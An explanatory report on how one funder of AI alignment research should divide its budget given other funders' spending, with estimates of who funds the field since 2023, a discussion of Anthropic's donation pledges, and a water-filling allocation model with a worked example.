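# How one funder of AI alignment research should allocate money when others fund the field too

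## The allocation problem when several funders share a field

AI alignment research is the study of how to build and deploy AI systems that follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and remain under human oversight and control. This definition comes from *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that runs a grant programme in the field. Much of the research concerns systems that do not exist yet, because methods that work on present models may stop working on more capable ones. Charitable foundations, AI companies, governments and wealthy individuals all fund the field, and nobody directs it as a whole. Each funder therefore faces an allocation problem, because it must divide its budget among competing lines of research while other funders with different opinions divide theirs.

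### Framings and the work they favour

An *alignment framing* is a way of dividing the alignment problem into subproblems. Two people can agree about the danger and read the same papers, yet want to fund different work because they divide the problem differently. A *research agenda* is a programme of work that follows from a framing and can receive grants. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a catalogue of about 800 links, lists dozens of agendas. Three of them show how much the framings differ.

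A funder who thinks the central problem is that nobody knows what goes on inside a trained model will naturally fund experiments on model internals. This work tries to reverse-engineer the network by breaking it into interacting components, stating formally what each one computes, and intervening on the components to check those statements.

Another funder may think the problem is supervision. People train today's models partly by judging their output, but they will no longer be able to do this once models are capable enough. The remedy is called scalable oversight, which *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) describes as ensuring alignment where direct evaluation is impossible or impractical. In one version, debate, AI systems argue against each other, on the theory that true claims are easier to argue for convincingly than false ones. This funder would support training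 methods that should keep working as models improve.

On a third view, both programmes are premature because nobody can yet say precisely what an agent, a goal or a concept is. Researchers in agent foundations are trying to supply the missing mathematics and philosophy, and their costs are mostly salaries.

Scalable oversight, reverse engineering and a theory of agents could all turn out to be useful. They compete for money because each rests on assumptions that could fail, and the work would then lose most of its value. An earlier catalogue, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, listed the assumptions behind scalable oversight as no huge jumps in capability and no irreversible misgeneralisation (a model learning the wrong lesson from training in a way that can't be corrected). It also judged that the big AI companies were relying almost entirely on that framing. Reverse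 engineering could produce an accurate description that leaves out the dangerous part. A theory of agents could arrive too late, or describe agents unlike the ones companies build. No cheap test can settle these questions in advance, so a funder has to work with probabilities.

### What a lone funder would do

A single funder that paid for the whole field should compare framings by *marginal value*, the expected good done by the next dollar given to a framing at its present level of funding. Expected good is what the work would achieve if the framing is right, weighted by the chance that it is. Marginal value normally falls as spending rises, since the best people and projects get money first. The funder should therefore give each dollar to the framing where it does the most good, until the next dollar would do equal good in every framing that receives money. A framing whose first dollar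 would do less good than that should get nothing.

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky guessed that past a certain point, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. He was writing about whole causes, such as farm animal welfare and the risks of advanced AI, but the arithmetic also applies to framings. Suppose one of ten options is five times as good as each of the others, and a tenth of the budget does one unit of good in an ordinary option. Spending the whole budget on the best option yields 5 × 2 = 10 units, while spreading it evenly yields 5 + 9 = 14.

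The lone funder's rule does better than both. If ten times the money doubles an option's value at every scale, marginal values are equal when the best option, which is five times as good as each of the others, gets ten times as much money as each of them. It then receives a little over half the budget, and the total value is about 15.7 units.

Karnofsky offered the tenfold figure as a rough intuition, and it deserves no more weight than that. He also conceded that the argument fails when one option is better by orders of magnitude. The point at which returns fall off can also move. In 2016 he put it somewhere above tens of millions of dollars a year for a cause like AI risk. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the same organisation was on track to commit over $1 billion in a year and still had more promising projects than people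 to work on them.

A *hedge* is money put into a framing the funder thinks less likely to be right, in case the favoured one fails. Investors hedge to avoid ruin, but philanthropists face nothing that corresponds to bankruptcy. Karnofsky and Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* both conclude that a philanthropist should aim for expected good and accept the risk of achieving none, so a wish to be safe does not justify a hedge. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* shows that, without diminishing returns, a funder who maximises expected good puts everything into the single best option. A hedge is justified when spending on the favoured framing has already pushed its marginal value below that of the runner-up, or when it keeps an option open, since the funder may later change its mind and training researchers takes time. Coefficient Giving's preferred argument for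 spreading money across causes is that they rest on moral values with no common scale. That argument applies poorly to alignment framings, whose backers want much the same outcome and disagree about how to get it.

### What other funders change

Returns diminish with total spending, whoever provides the money, so a funder should consider the *combined portfolio*, the total that all funders spend on each framing. In the example with ten options, if another funder with an equal budget has already put all of it into the best one, the ideal division of the combined budget still gives that option a little over half. The first funder has supplied nearly all of that, so the second should put about 5% of its money there and spread the rest over the other nine. An outsider who saw only the second funder's grants would conclude that it thought badly of the option it rates highest.

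A *funding gap* is the difference between what a framing receives from all funders and what a given funder thinks it should receive in total. Funders disagree about the second figure, so one can see a large gap where another sees none for the same framing. *Room for more funding* is a narrower term for the amount that a particular organisation could still spend well.

Donors who agree can still allocate their money badly. EA Forum's *Philanthropic coordination* describes two donors with $10,000 each and two charities that can each use exactly $10,000. If each donor picks a charity at random, half the time both pick the same one, which then has more than it can use while the other has nothing. Anticipating each other's choices can make the result worse. Suppose both donors have the same favourite but different second choices. If each expects the other to fund the favourite and gives to a second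 choice instead, the charity they both like best gets nothing. This is *free riding*, which means leaving others to pay for something one also values so as to spend one's own money elsewhere. Two foundations that both rate interpretability highest could leave it unfunded in the same way, each trusting the other to fund it.

Other funders also react to a grant. Suppose an interpretability group needs $2 million and a large foundation plans to provide all of it. A smaller funder gives $1 million first, so the foundation cuts its own grant to $1 million. When one funder's grant leads others to give less to the same thing, it is called *crowding out*. If the foundation then spends the spare million on debate, donors say it has *funged* the gift. The group has the same $2 million it would have had anyway, and the smaller funder has in effect paid for research on debate. A grant can also lead others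 to give more, which is called *crowding in*, and funders sometimes arrange this deliberately. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the investor Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a joint grant process, on condition that other funders put in $10 million.

Funders' expectations of each other also complicate allocation. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, met this problem early, as a donor to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. It could have waited each year to see what individuals gave and then filled the remaining gaps. But in notes on economic models of donor coordination, Open Philanthropy (2016) warned that people would eventually realise their donations made no difference, and some would move to less effective charities.

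GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) describes a donor who privately told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that GiveWell thought should receive at most $6.3 million. The donor would have set the limit at $8.3 million. If GiveWell had made full use of this information, it would have steered its followers' money elsewhere, and SCI would have ended with about $6.3 million, as if the donor had given nothing. If the donor had kept quiet, SCI would have ended with about $7.3 million. GiveWell set its target halfway between these amounts, at $6.8 million, because punishing candour would have taught donors to hide their plans. The donor's $1 million therefore increased SCI's funding by about $500,000.

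GiveWell's ideal for simpler cases was that two willing donors should each pay half. Under *splitting*, a funder commits in advance to a fixed share of a funding gap, whatever others give. A small donor's extra dollar then raises the recipient's income by a full dollar, although Reflective Disequilibrium's *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) argues that some of this advantage is lost when an unfilled gap carries over into the next year.

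### What each kind of funder can pay for

How another funder reacts to a gift depends partly on what it can fund. If a foundation cannot legally pay for something, a gift for that purpose cannot crowd out the foundation's money.

Philanthropies have the most freedom in choosing what research to fund. They can start organisations and back work that no company would sell and no ministry would understand. But Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint, and many foundations take no unsolicited proposals. A 2024 guide for donors, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, listed what the largest philanthropy was leaving unfunded and why. Foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns, many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear under American influence, and most agent foundations work had fallen below the funder's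 bar. Only the last of these reasons reflects a judgement that the work is not good enough. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) called for others to fund the field, partly on the ground that more funders would make a more effective coalition.

AI companies mainly fund work on their own models. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff across the industry adjust models' behaviour by optimising their output, which also improves the product. A company is a poor source of money for research that might embarrass it. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that companies have incentives to prefer solutions that help their finances, and that outside researchers may find it easier to dissent. ARM Fund has a stake in this conclusion because it raises money for outside researchers, but the incentive is real. Companies do support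 outside researchers through shared funds. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes one worth over $10 million, with contributions from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies.

Government funding can attract researchers from many disciplines. AISI's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and chose 60 projects in fields including economics, learning theory and cognitive science. But government programmes can also have strict eligibility rules. The current call of AI Forge, a programme of two American research agencies, is open only to US universities, which excludes the independent researchers and small non-profits that do much of the field's more unusual work.

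Individual donors face the fewest rules. They can give to a political campaign, or to one researcher with no institution, and do it within days. But they usually lack the time and expertise to judge proposals, so many follow an adviser or give to a fund. Their influence may soon grow. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. However, the Astralis Foundation, which pools donations for AI safety, accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees.

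The four kinds of funder overlap. Good Ventures is a couple's fortune managed with professional staff, and the Alignment Project combines public, company and philanthropic money. A grantee may also depend on several funders at once, as the research organisation FAR.AI does. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters.

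### The order of the work

A funder has to start by mapping who already pays for what, because the value of additional money depends on how much each kind of work already receives. It can then calculate which division of its own budget would most improve the combined portfolio. This will reveal gaps, but the funder needs to know why a gap exists before deciding to fill it. Other funders may have examined the agenda and rejected it, rules may forbid them to fund it, or nobody may have looked at it. Once it knows the cause, the funder can estimate how others would respond to a grant. It can then judge how far to rely on them to support, as a hedge, framings it does not want to fund itself. Finally, it has to choose whether to make an agreement with the other funders, pool decisions with them, or continue to decide alone.

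## Who pays for alignment research, and how that has changed since 2023

To see what other funders are doing, a funder needs a table of dollars spent in one year, with a row for each funder and a column for each framing. Each column's sum is the combined spending on that framing. Published figures almost never come in this form. Foundations report their giving under their own headings, AI companies disclose little about what they spend on safety, and people who count work by research agenda mostly count researchers. Building the table therefore means starting with each funder's total, correcting it, and dividing what is left among framings as well as the evidence allows.

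### The field in 2023

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, which ended a charitable fund that had briefly been one of the field's larger donors. Few funders remained. In 2023, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, spent about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, spent about $4 million. Universities added about $11 million, nearly all of it from one programme of the US National Science Foundation, and small donors gave perhaps $2 million.

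Spending on safety research inside AI companies was harder to estimate. The usual method is to guess how many people work on safety at each company, look up a typical salary, and double it to cover taxes, offices and equipment. For Anthropic, this meant 10 to 40 people at about $600,000 each. The combined estimate for Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Conjecture, a smaller company, was $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The doubling was rough, since total expenses at two non-profits with public tax returns were 1.6 and 3.3 times wages. It also made little allowance for computing, and companies can give their researchers far more of that than charities can.

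These items add up to about $125 million, but the true total was nearer $120 million because some of the money is counted twice. Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million that year and was contributing $5 million to the National Science Foundation's two-year programme. Late in 2023 the Frontier Model Forum and OpenAI each announced another $10 million for outside researchers, but that money could have paid for very little work before the year ended.

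### Foundations and donor advisers in 2025 and 2026

Most of the funders from 2023 are still active, and several are now much larger. The only large newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it. Longview Philanthropy moves most of its money by recommending grants to the wealthy donors it advises. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss non-profit, and Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The table shows their AI safety giving in millions of dollars. The figures come from a digest of funders compiled in July 2026 from grant lists, websites and job advertisements.

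| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | What the 2026 figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | A forecast by its own staff |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Growth in the first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A guess from $130 million announced by July and a plan for $1 billion across all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | An upper limit it has stated |
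| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | The middle of an announced range of $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | A guess |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | Its first round only |
| Four smaller funds | 20 | 20 | Past averages and partial-year figures |
| Total | 555 | 1,790 | |

The four smaller funds are the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund, BlueDot Impact and the Long-Term Future Fund. Giving roughly triples between the two years, and Coefficient's share of it falls from about 72% to 56%. The field still depends heavily on Coefficient, which gets most of its money from one couple. Their foundation withdrew from several kinds of work in 2024.

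Evidence published since July mostly supports the forecast in Coefficient's row. Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) put AI grants from Good Ventures at around $1 billion for the year, with more to come from dozens of other funders that Coefficient advises. Coefficient Giving has since reported commitments of $352 million in August alone, about as much as in the whole of 2025. There had been reason to doubt the forecast, because in March Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, as the organisation preferred to spend scarce staff time on creating grantees that could grow later.

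Coefficient's totals still don't quite add up. According to The Next Web, it was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. That leaves about $1 billion for everything else, yet Coefficient counts over $1 billion for AI and more than $150 million for biosecurity, and it also funds farm animal welfare. The most likely explanation is that some figures record commitments and others record payments. An outsider can trust even the best-documented row only to within perhaps 20%.

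The forecast in Longview's row is much less reliable. According to its website, Longview had directed $89 million to AI risk by the end of 2025 and $266 million by June. The forecast assumes that the second half of the year will match the first, but one or two very large gifts in the spring could account for the increase.

### Governments

Government funding is easy to overcount because ministers announce several years' money at once. Canada's AI safety institute has CAD$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. Australia's has A$29.9 million over four years, or about US$5 million a year. Britain has made two larger commitments. AISI has a budget of about £50 million a year, and the research agency ARIA runs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. Much of AISI's work is testing models, so only part of its budget counts as funding for alignment research.

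The Alignment Project clearly funds alignment research. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* puts its resources at more than £27 million. Its first round of grants went to projects in eight countries, and a second was due to open in the summer of 2026. The £27 million includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, which AISI distributes through its existing grant process (Business Today, 2026). Listing the whole programme under government funding and OpenAI's donation under company funding therefore counts the £5.6 million twice.

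Some tallies show governments overtaking philanthropy as the field's main source of money around 2023 because they count whole multi-year government budgets but only individually listed philanthropic grants. The government programmes in the fullest such tally, from Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union, total about $339 million across all years, which is less than Coefficient committed in August 2026.

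### AI companies

A company's accounts mix the salaries and computing costs of safety research with its other spending. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* cites spending of £1.3 billion for all of Google DeepMind in 2024, which excludes most of the computing behind its main models. So the only way to estimate the safety portion is still to count the people working on safety and multiply by an average cost per person.

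The best starting point is the review's figure of more than 500 full-time staff who adjust models' behaviour. At the 2023 cost of $600,000 each, 500 people would come to $300 million a year. Pay has risen a lot since then. Coefficient Giving says that some people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at the big companies. At $2 million each, the same 500 people would cost $1 billion a year. A range of $300 million to $1 billion, excluding computing costs, is about as precise as the evidence permits.

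The head count is as uncertain as the price. A separate estimate for 2025 found only about 600 people doing technical safety research, up from 300 in 2022. That estimate and the head count above can both be right only if they use different definitions. They probably do, because much of the work that makes a model follow instructions is ordinary product development, which one count may include and the other leave out. The review also puts safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of five leading companies. Anthropic had 5,300 employees when it listed its shares, according to the Associated Press, so if the percentage still holds, fewer than 265 of them were in safety teams.

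It matters little to a funder outside the companies whether product-related alignment work gets $300 million or $1 billion, because another $5 million from a foundation would hardly change it in either case. Accurate figures matter much more for work that a company does with a team of ten, such as a particular interpretability method, because a few extra researchers elsewhere could double the total effort.

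### What "AI safety" includes

Most of the money in the table does not pay for alignment research. Coefficient's own figures for its 2024 funding differ by a factor of six, depending on the source and what is counted. The technical safety grants in its public database add up to about $28 million, while the figure in its chief executive's letter is $46 million. The total rises to $168 million when security and fieldbuilding (training programmes, events and other work that brings people into the field) are included.

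For 2025, the letter reports $157 million for technical safety across more than 200 grants. That is 45% of the $351 million Coefficient Giving reports for the three headings together, and 39% of the $400 million in the table. If the 45% share held in 2026, about $450 million of the $1 billion would go to technical safety, but Coefficient has not published a breakdown of that total.

Other funders' AI spending also includes work other than alignment research. Macroscopic's AI programme concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Tallinn's stated priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, so a good part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant money goes to policy. Schmidt Sciences supports safety research at universities, but most of its AI spending is on other things.

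The OpenAI Foundation calls its programme "AI resilience". Its *Resilience in the age of AI* says that the early OpenAI team thought making AI go well was mainly a matter of solving technical alignment, and that the foundation now regards alignment as central but only part of what is needed. The programme covers four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. If the $250 million in the table were divided evenly among them, model safety would get $62.5 million. Nothing published suggests an even division, but the calculation illustrates how much smaller the amount for model safety could be than the total.

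A rough correction for 2025 counts Coefficient's $157 million and Schmidt's $10 million in full. The other funders in the table gave about $145 million. If between a quarter and three quarters of that went to technical research, philanthropy paid for roughly $200 million to $280 million of technical research in 2025, at most about half the headline total.

### Money that passes through several hands

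Funders often give to other funders, so the same money can be counted twice. Coefficient supports BlueDot, which also makes grants, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Lightcone Commons gets money from Tallinn, Good Ventures co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. Longview and a donor it advises may both report the same grant. Coefficient also directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all its causes.

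Across the whole field, these overlaps are small beside $1.8 billion, but they are large for the small funds that support the least conventional work. In 2023, the money from Open Philanthropy equalled nearly half of what the Long-Term Future Fund granted.

The simplest rule is to count each dollar once, in the row of whoever chose the final recipient, and to record where it came from in a separate column. The chooser's opinions determine which framing receives the money and how the grant would change if someone else funded the same work. The origin matters because five regranting funds that seem independent could all lose their money through a single decision if they depend on one fortune.

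### From funders to framings

Once each row contains only alignment research and each dollar appears once, the map-maker can divide the rows among framings. For a framing *f*, the total in one year is:

T(f) = Σ (G − R) × a × s(f) + N(f) × c + K(f)

The sum runs over all outside funders. *G* is what a funder gave under its AI heading that year, *R* is what it passed to other funders on the list, *a* is the share of *G* − *R* that paid for alignment research, and *s*(*f*) is the fraction of that alignment money that went to framing *f*. *N*(*f*) is the number of company researchers working within framing *f*, *c* is the yearly cost of each researcher, and *K*(*f*) is the computing they use beyond what *c* covers.

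Suppose a foundation gives $105 million under its AI heading, of which $5 million goes to a small regranting fund. It spends $40 million of the other $100 million on alignment research. The regranting fund distributes $10 million, all of it for alignment. A government announces $20 million over four years, of which $5 million counts toward this year. Companies employ 50 people on interpretability and 60 on scalable oversight, at a cost of $600,000 each. Once someone has read and sorted the grants, the map in millions of dollars might look like this, excluding extra computing.

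| | Interpretability | Scalable oversight | Agent foundations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 12 | 24 | 4 | 40 |
| Regranting fund | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Government | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Companies | 30 | 36 | 0 | 66 |
| Combined | 45 | 67 | 9 | 121 |

The three outside funders announced $135 million in total but paid for $55 million of alignment research that year. The announced total also leaves out the companies' spending and doesn't show the most useful fact in the table, that a fund with 7% of the announced money provides more than half of the funding for agent foundations.

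Sorting real grants by kind of work is slow but mostly feasible, because the recipient and title usually make it clear. If an organisation has several agendas, its funding can be split roughly by the number of staff on each. Training programmes are harder to sort. MATS, which places new researchers with mentors, reports that over 80% of its former participants now work full-time in AI safety and security, and they work on all sorts of agendas. It is better to give training a separate column than to divide its funding according to what participants went on to do, because the next cohort may choose differently and the division would make popular agendas look deliberately funded.

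The available totals for each research direction are not yet good enough to guide how a funder allocates money. One dataset covers 79 grants made up to June 2026, worth $763.6 million, and sorts most of them by research direction. It assigns about $326 million to fieldbuilding, $97 million to evaluations (tests of what models can do and how they behave) and only $1 million to interpretability. The interpretability figure is too low and makes the area look more neglected than it is. Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI $2.6 million for interpretability research in a single grant in November 2023, more than twice the dataset's total for that direction. The dataset also leaves out company research teams and counts private investment separately, including $50 million raised by the interpretability company Goodfire. The evaluations figure is too high because it consists largely of the entire budgets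 of national institutes.

The *Shallow review* estimates staff numbers for some agendas, which avoids the problem of unlisted grants. But each entry is based on only about two hours of work, and the ranges are wide. For unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge or behaviour from a trained model, the review estimates 10 to 50 full-time staff. At $300,000 to $600,000 each, the range of the 2023 estimates of company costs, that comes to between $3 million and $30 million a year. An extra $5 million would more than double spending on unlearning at the low end and increase it by a sixth at the high end.

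The columns also overlap because people and papers can appear under more than one agenda, so adding the review's staff estimates together would count some researchers several times. The review's *Methodology* page explains this overlap and says that the compilers used only public information and did not collate funding figures. Individual estimates can at least distinguish an agenda with hundreds of staff from one with a few dozen. A funder who needs more detail on a particular agenda would do better to ask the ten or twenty groups working on it what they spent last year and who paid.

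### Money spent, committed and promised

A yearly map of funding should show the money researchers can use that year. Money is *spent* when a grantee has received and used it, *committed* when a funder has approved a specific grant but not yet paid all of it, and *promised* when someone has announced an intention without naming a recipient. All three appear in the news as dollars for AI safety.

Much of Coefficient's growth in 2026 is in multi-year commitments. It has approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they are misaligned, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, averaging about $35 million and $23 million a year respectively. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, which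 will need time to hire people before it can spend on that scale. So research will grow less steeply than commitments in 2026, and more of the growth will come in 2027 and 2028.

The OpenAI Foundation shows how far apart the categories can be within one funder. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports the value of its interests in OpenAI at the end of 2025. Its grants during that year were about $41 million, or 0.025% of the value of its assets. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same tax filing, adds that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants in the eight months to early December 2026 and had by then paid out hundreds of millions. These payments and approvals are growing fast, but they cover all its causes. The foundation also says it expects to put $25 billion into AI resilience and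 life sciences over the coming years, but it has not said how it will divide the money between the two or how much will reach alignment.

FTX is the field's main example of a funder failing to deliver promised money. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and became a major donor within months. It pledged about $160 million, not all of it for AI. By August, its grants for AI safety totaled $32 million by one count and $18.7 million by a stricter one. They included $1.5 million to a Cornell mathematician working on alignment theory and $6.6 million to Redwood Research.

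When FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, the Future Fund's payments stopped. Many recipients also had to return what they had received after 11 August, so money that would reasonably have been counted as spent became a debt. Redwood was less exposed than groups that relied on the Future Fund alone, because its grant dated from July and it had another large supporter. Even so, its recorded grants from Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund together fell from $17.3 million in 2022 to $5.3 million in 2023. Its spending need not have fallen as sharply, since grants often cover more than one year.

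FTX's collapse could also hurt other funders that had received no money from it. If a foundation had declined to fund a research agenda in the summer of 2022 because FTX's Future Fund was paying for it, then by the end of the year the agenda had no money and the foundation had spent its own budget elsewhere.

Companies can also go back on commitments to support alignment research. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, which was to receive 20% of the company's computing power over four years for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders left. Anyone who had assumed from the announcement that scalable oversight was well supported had to reconsider within a year.

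### Anthropic's listing

The largest promises now come from Anthropic and its owners. The company raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. Three kinds of giving depend on the result of that sale, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out the terms of each. The values below use the closing price on 23 November, $87.64.

| Source | Approximate value | When money could move |
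|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable announced |
| Shares pledged by employees | $21 billion | When their lock-up ends, by mid-May 2027 |
| Company match on those pledges | $49 billion | Follows the employees' gifts |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $118 billion | Some shares around mid-May 2027, the rest by mid-November 2027 |

The Public Benefit Fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, which has contributed 846.8 million shares to it, 5% of the total. The board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by half above a baseline, reportedly the offer price, so the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share. This is the firmest of the promises because the shares are already in the fund, but it is also the least likely to pay for alignment research. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports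 Anthropic as saying that its safety and interpretability research will continue inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving. Anthropic has mentioned using it to soften AI's effects on jobs.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company matches the shares they pledge three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. After a listing, a lock-up forbids holders to sell their shares, for up to 180 days in most cases. It could end earlier, once the company has reported results for the first quarter of 2027. Many of the shares will then go into donor-advised funds, which give donors tax relief at once and let them choose the charity later. The law sets no deadline for paying the money out.

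The founders' pledge is the largest of these commitments and the weakest. Anthropic's prospectus calls such pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the seven founders have not settled amounts, timing or recipients. The lock-up on their shares lasts up to 365 days but could end sooner, after results for the third quarter of 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian quoted by the Associated Press, thinks AI donors may well give faster than earlier generations did, but says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

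All of these values depend on one share price. In the first three days of trading, the shares traded as high as $111.50 and closed as low as $87.64. The Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the match were together worth about $156 billion at $95 a share, $144 billion at $87.64 and $136 billion at the offer price.

For alignment, though, the share price is a smaller uncertainty than the portion of this money that will go to the field, which nobody has fixed. If 1% of the $144 billion reached alignment research over ten years, that would be $144 million a year, a little less than Coefficient's technical safety team gave in 2025. At 0.1%, it would be $14 million a year, less than half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away. At 5%, it would be $720 million a year. The highest of these amounts is fifty times the lowest, whereas the move from $95 to the offer price changed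 the total by about 13%.

Anthropic's funding choices so far offer a little evidence. Canelakes lists $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on work, $150 million for a fellowship that places people in non-profits to help those organizations use AI, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco, none of which is for alignment research. Anthropic's employees may choose differently. The Associated Press reports that global health and animal welfare charities are courting them, and that some of them already have ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long supported AI safety.

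The new money may not add much variety to the opinions about what to fund. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* names Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation as the two expected channels for new AI wealth. If Anthropic's employees give through Coefficient, funding could grow for the framings it already favours but not for those it rejects. Existing funders are also financially exposed to the same companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025. A fall in AI shares could therefore reduce several sources of funding at once.

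A funder estimating what others will give to alignment in 2026 should count nothing from the Anthropic pledges. For 2027 and later, it makes sense to prepare two estimates, one with no new money and one with, say, 1% of the pledged money reaching alignment over ten years, and to see which planned grants look right under both. The pledges are already affecting spending. Coefficient Giving says it is scaling up partly so that organisations will be ready to use a wave of new donations. If those donations come late or go to other causes, other funders will have to cover the staff and leases that the organisations took on in anticipation.

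## Calculating the best allocation given what others spend

A map of the field shows how much everyone else will spend on each framing this year. To decide on its own grants, a funder also needs to judge how good each framing is and guess how fast returns diminish. It can then calculate the best allocation, although some of the inputs are uncertain enough to change the answer.

### The model

The funder gives each framing *i* a weight pᵢ, which is the chance that the framing is right multiplied by the good that work on it would do if so. Only the ratios between weights matter, so it is convenient to make them add up to one. Other funders spend Oᵢ on the framing, and the funder adds xᵢ from its budget B. If f(s) is the progress that total spending of s buys, the funder should choose the grants that maximise

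V = p₁f(O₁ + x₁) + p₂f(O₂ + x₂) + … + pₙf(Oₙ + xₙ)

The grants must add up to B, and none can be negative, because a funder can't withdraw money that others have given. The function f is increasing and concave, so each extra dollar buys something, but less than the dollar before it.

The marginal value of framing *i*, the amount one more dollar for it adds to V, is pᵢf′(Oᵢ + xᵢ). The lone funder's rule still holds, but it now applies to the combined spending of all funders. In the best plan, every framing the funder supports ends with the same marginal value, and no other framing has a higher one. Otherwise, the funder could raise V by moving a dollar from a framing it supports to one with a higher marginal value.

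Engineers solve the same problem when they divide a transmitter's power among radio channels. In *New Viewpoint and Algorithms for Water-Filling Solutions in Wireless Communications*, Xing, Jing and colleagues (2018) prove that any plan meeting these conditions is the best one, as long as f is strictly concave. To find that plan with their method, the funder divides its budget into small portions and gives each one to whichever framing has the highest marginal value at that moment. The first framing funded receives every portion until its marginal value falls to that of the second-highest. After that, the funder splits the money between the two so that their marginal values stay equal, and adds other framings if that shared value falls to theirs.

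### A worked example

This example uses an invented field with three framings and a funder with $20 million. Returns are logarithmic, so f(s) = log s and the marginal value of spending on framing i is pᵢ/(Oᵢ + xᵢ). Doubling the total spending on a framing halves the value of the next dollar. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Weight | Others spend | Marginal value before the grant | Grant if nobody else gave | Grant given what others spend | Final total |
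|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.5 | 80 | 0.00625 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Scalable oversight | 0.3 | 15 | 0.02 | 6 | 9 | 24 |
| Agent foundations | 0.2 | 5 | 0.04 | 4 | 11 | 16 |

If no one else funded the field, the funder would divide its money in proportion to the weights. Because others do, it gives the first 5 to agent foundations, which starts with the highest marginal value. That lowers the marginal value of agent foundations to 0.02, level with scalable oversight. The funder then gives 9 of the remaining 15 to scalable oversight and 6 more to agent foundations, which brings both down to 0.0125. Interpretability gets nothing, even though the funder thinks it is the best of the three, because its marginal value is never above 0.00625.

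Engineers call this method water-filling because it resembles pouring water over an uneven floor. *Water Filling in Communications*, by Gowers, Hill and colleagues, sets out a textbook version with logarithmic returns, in which each channel has its own floor. Here each framing is a tank as wide as its weight, with a floor at height Oᵢ/pᵢ. The floors are at 160 for interpretability, 50 for scalable oversight and 25 for agent foundations. The funder's 20 fills the two lower tanks to a height of 80, which is below the interpretability floor, so interpretability gets nothing.

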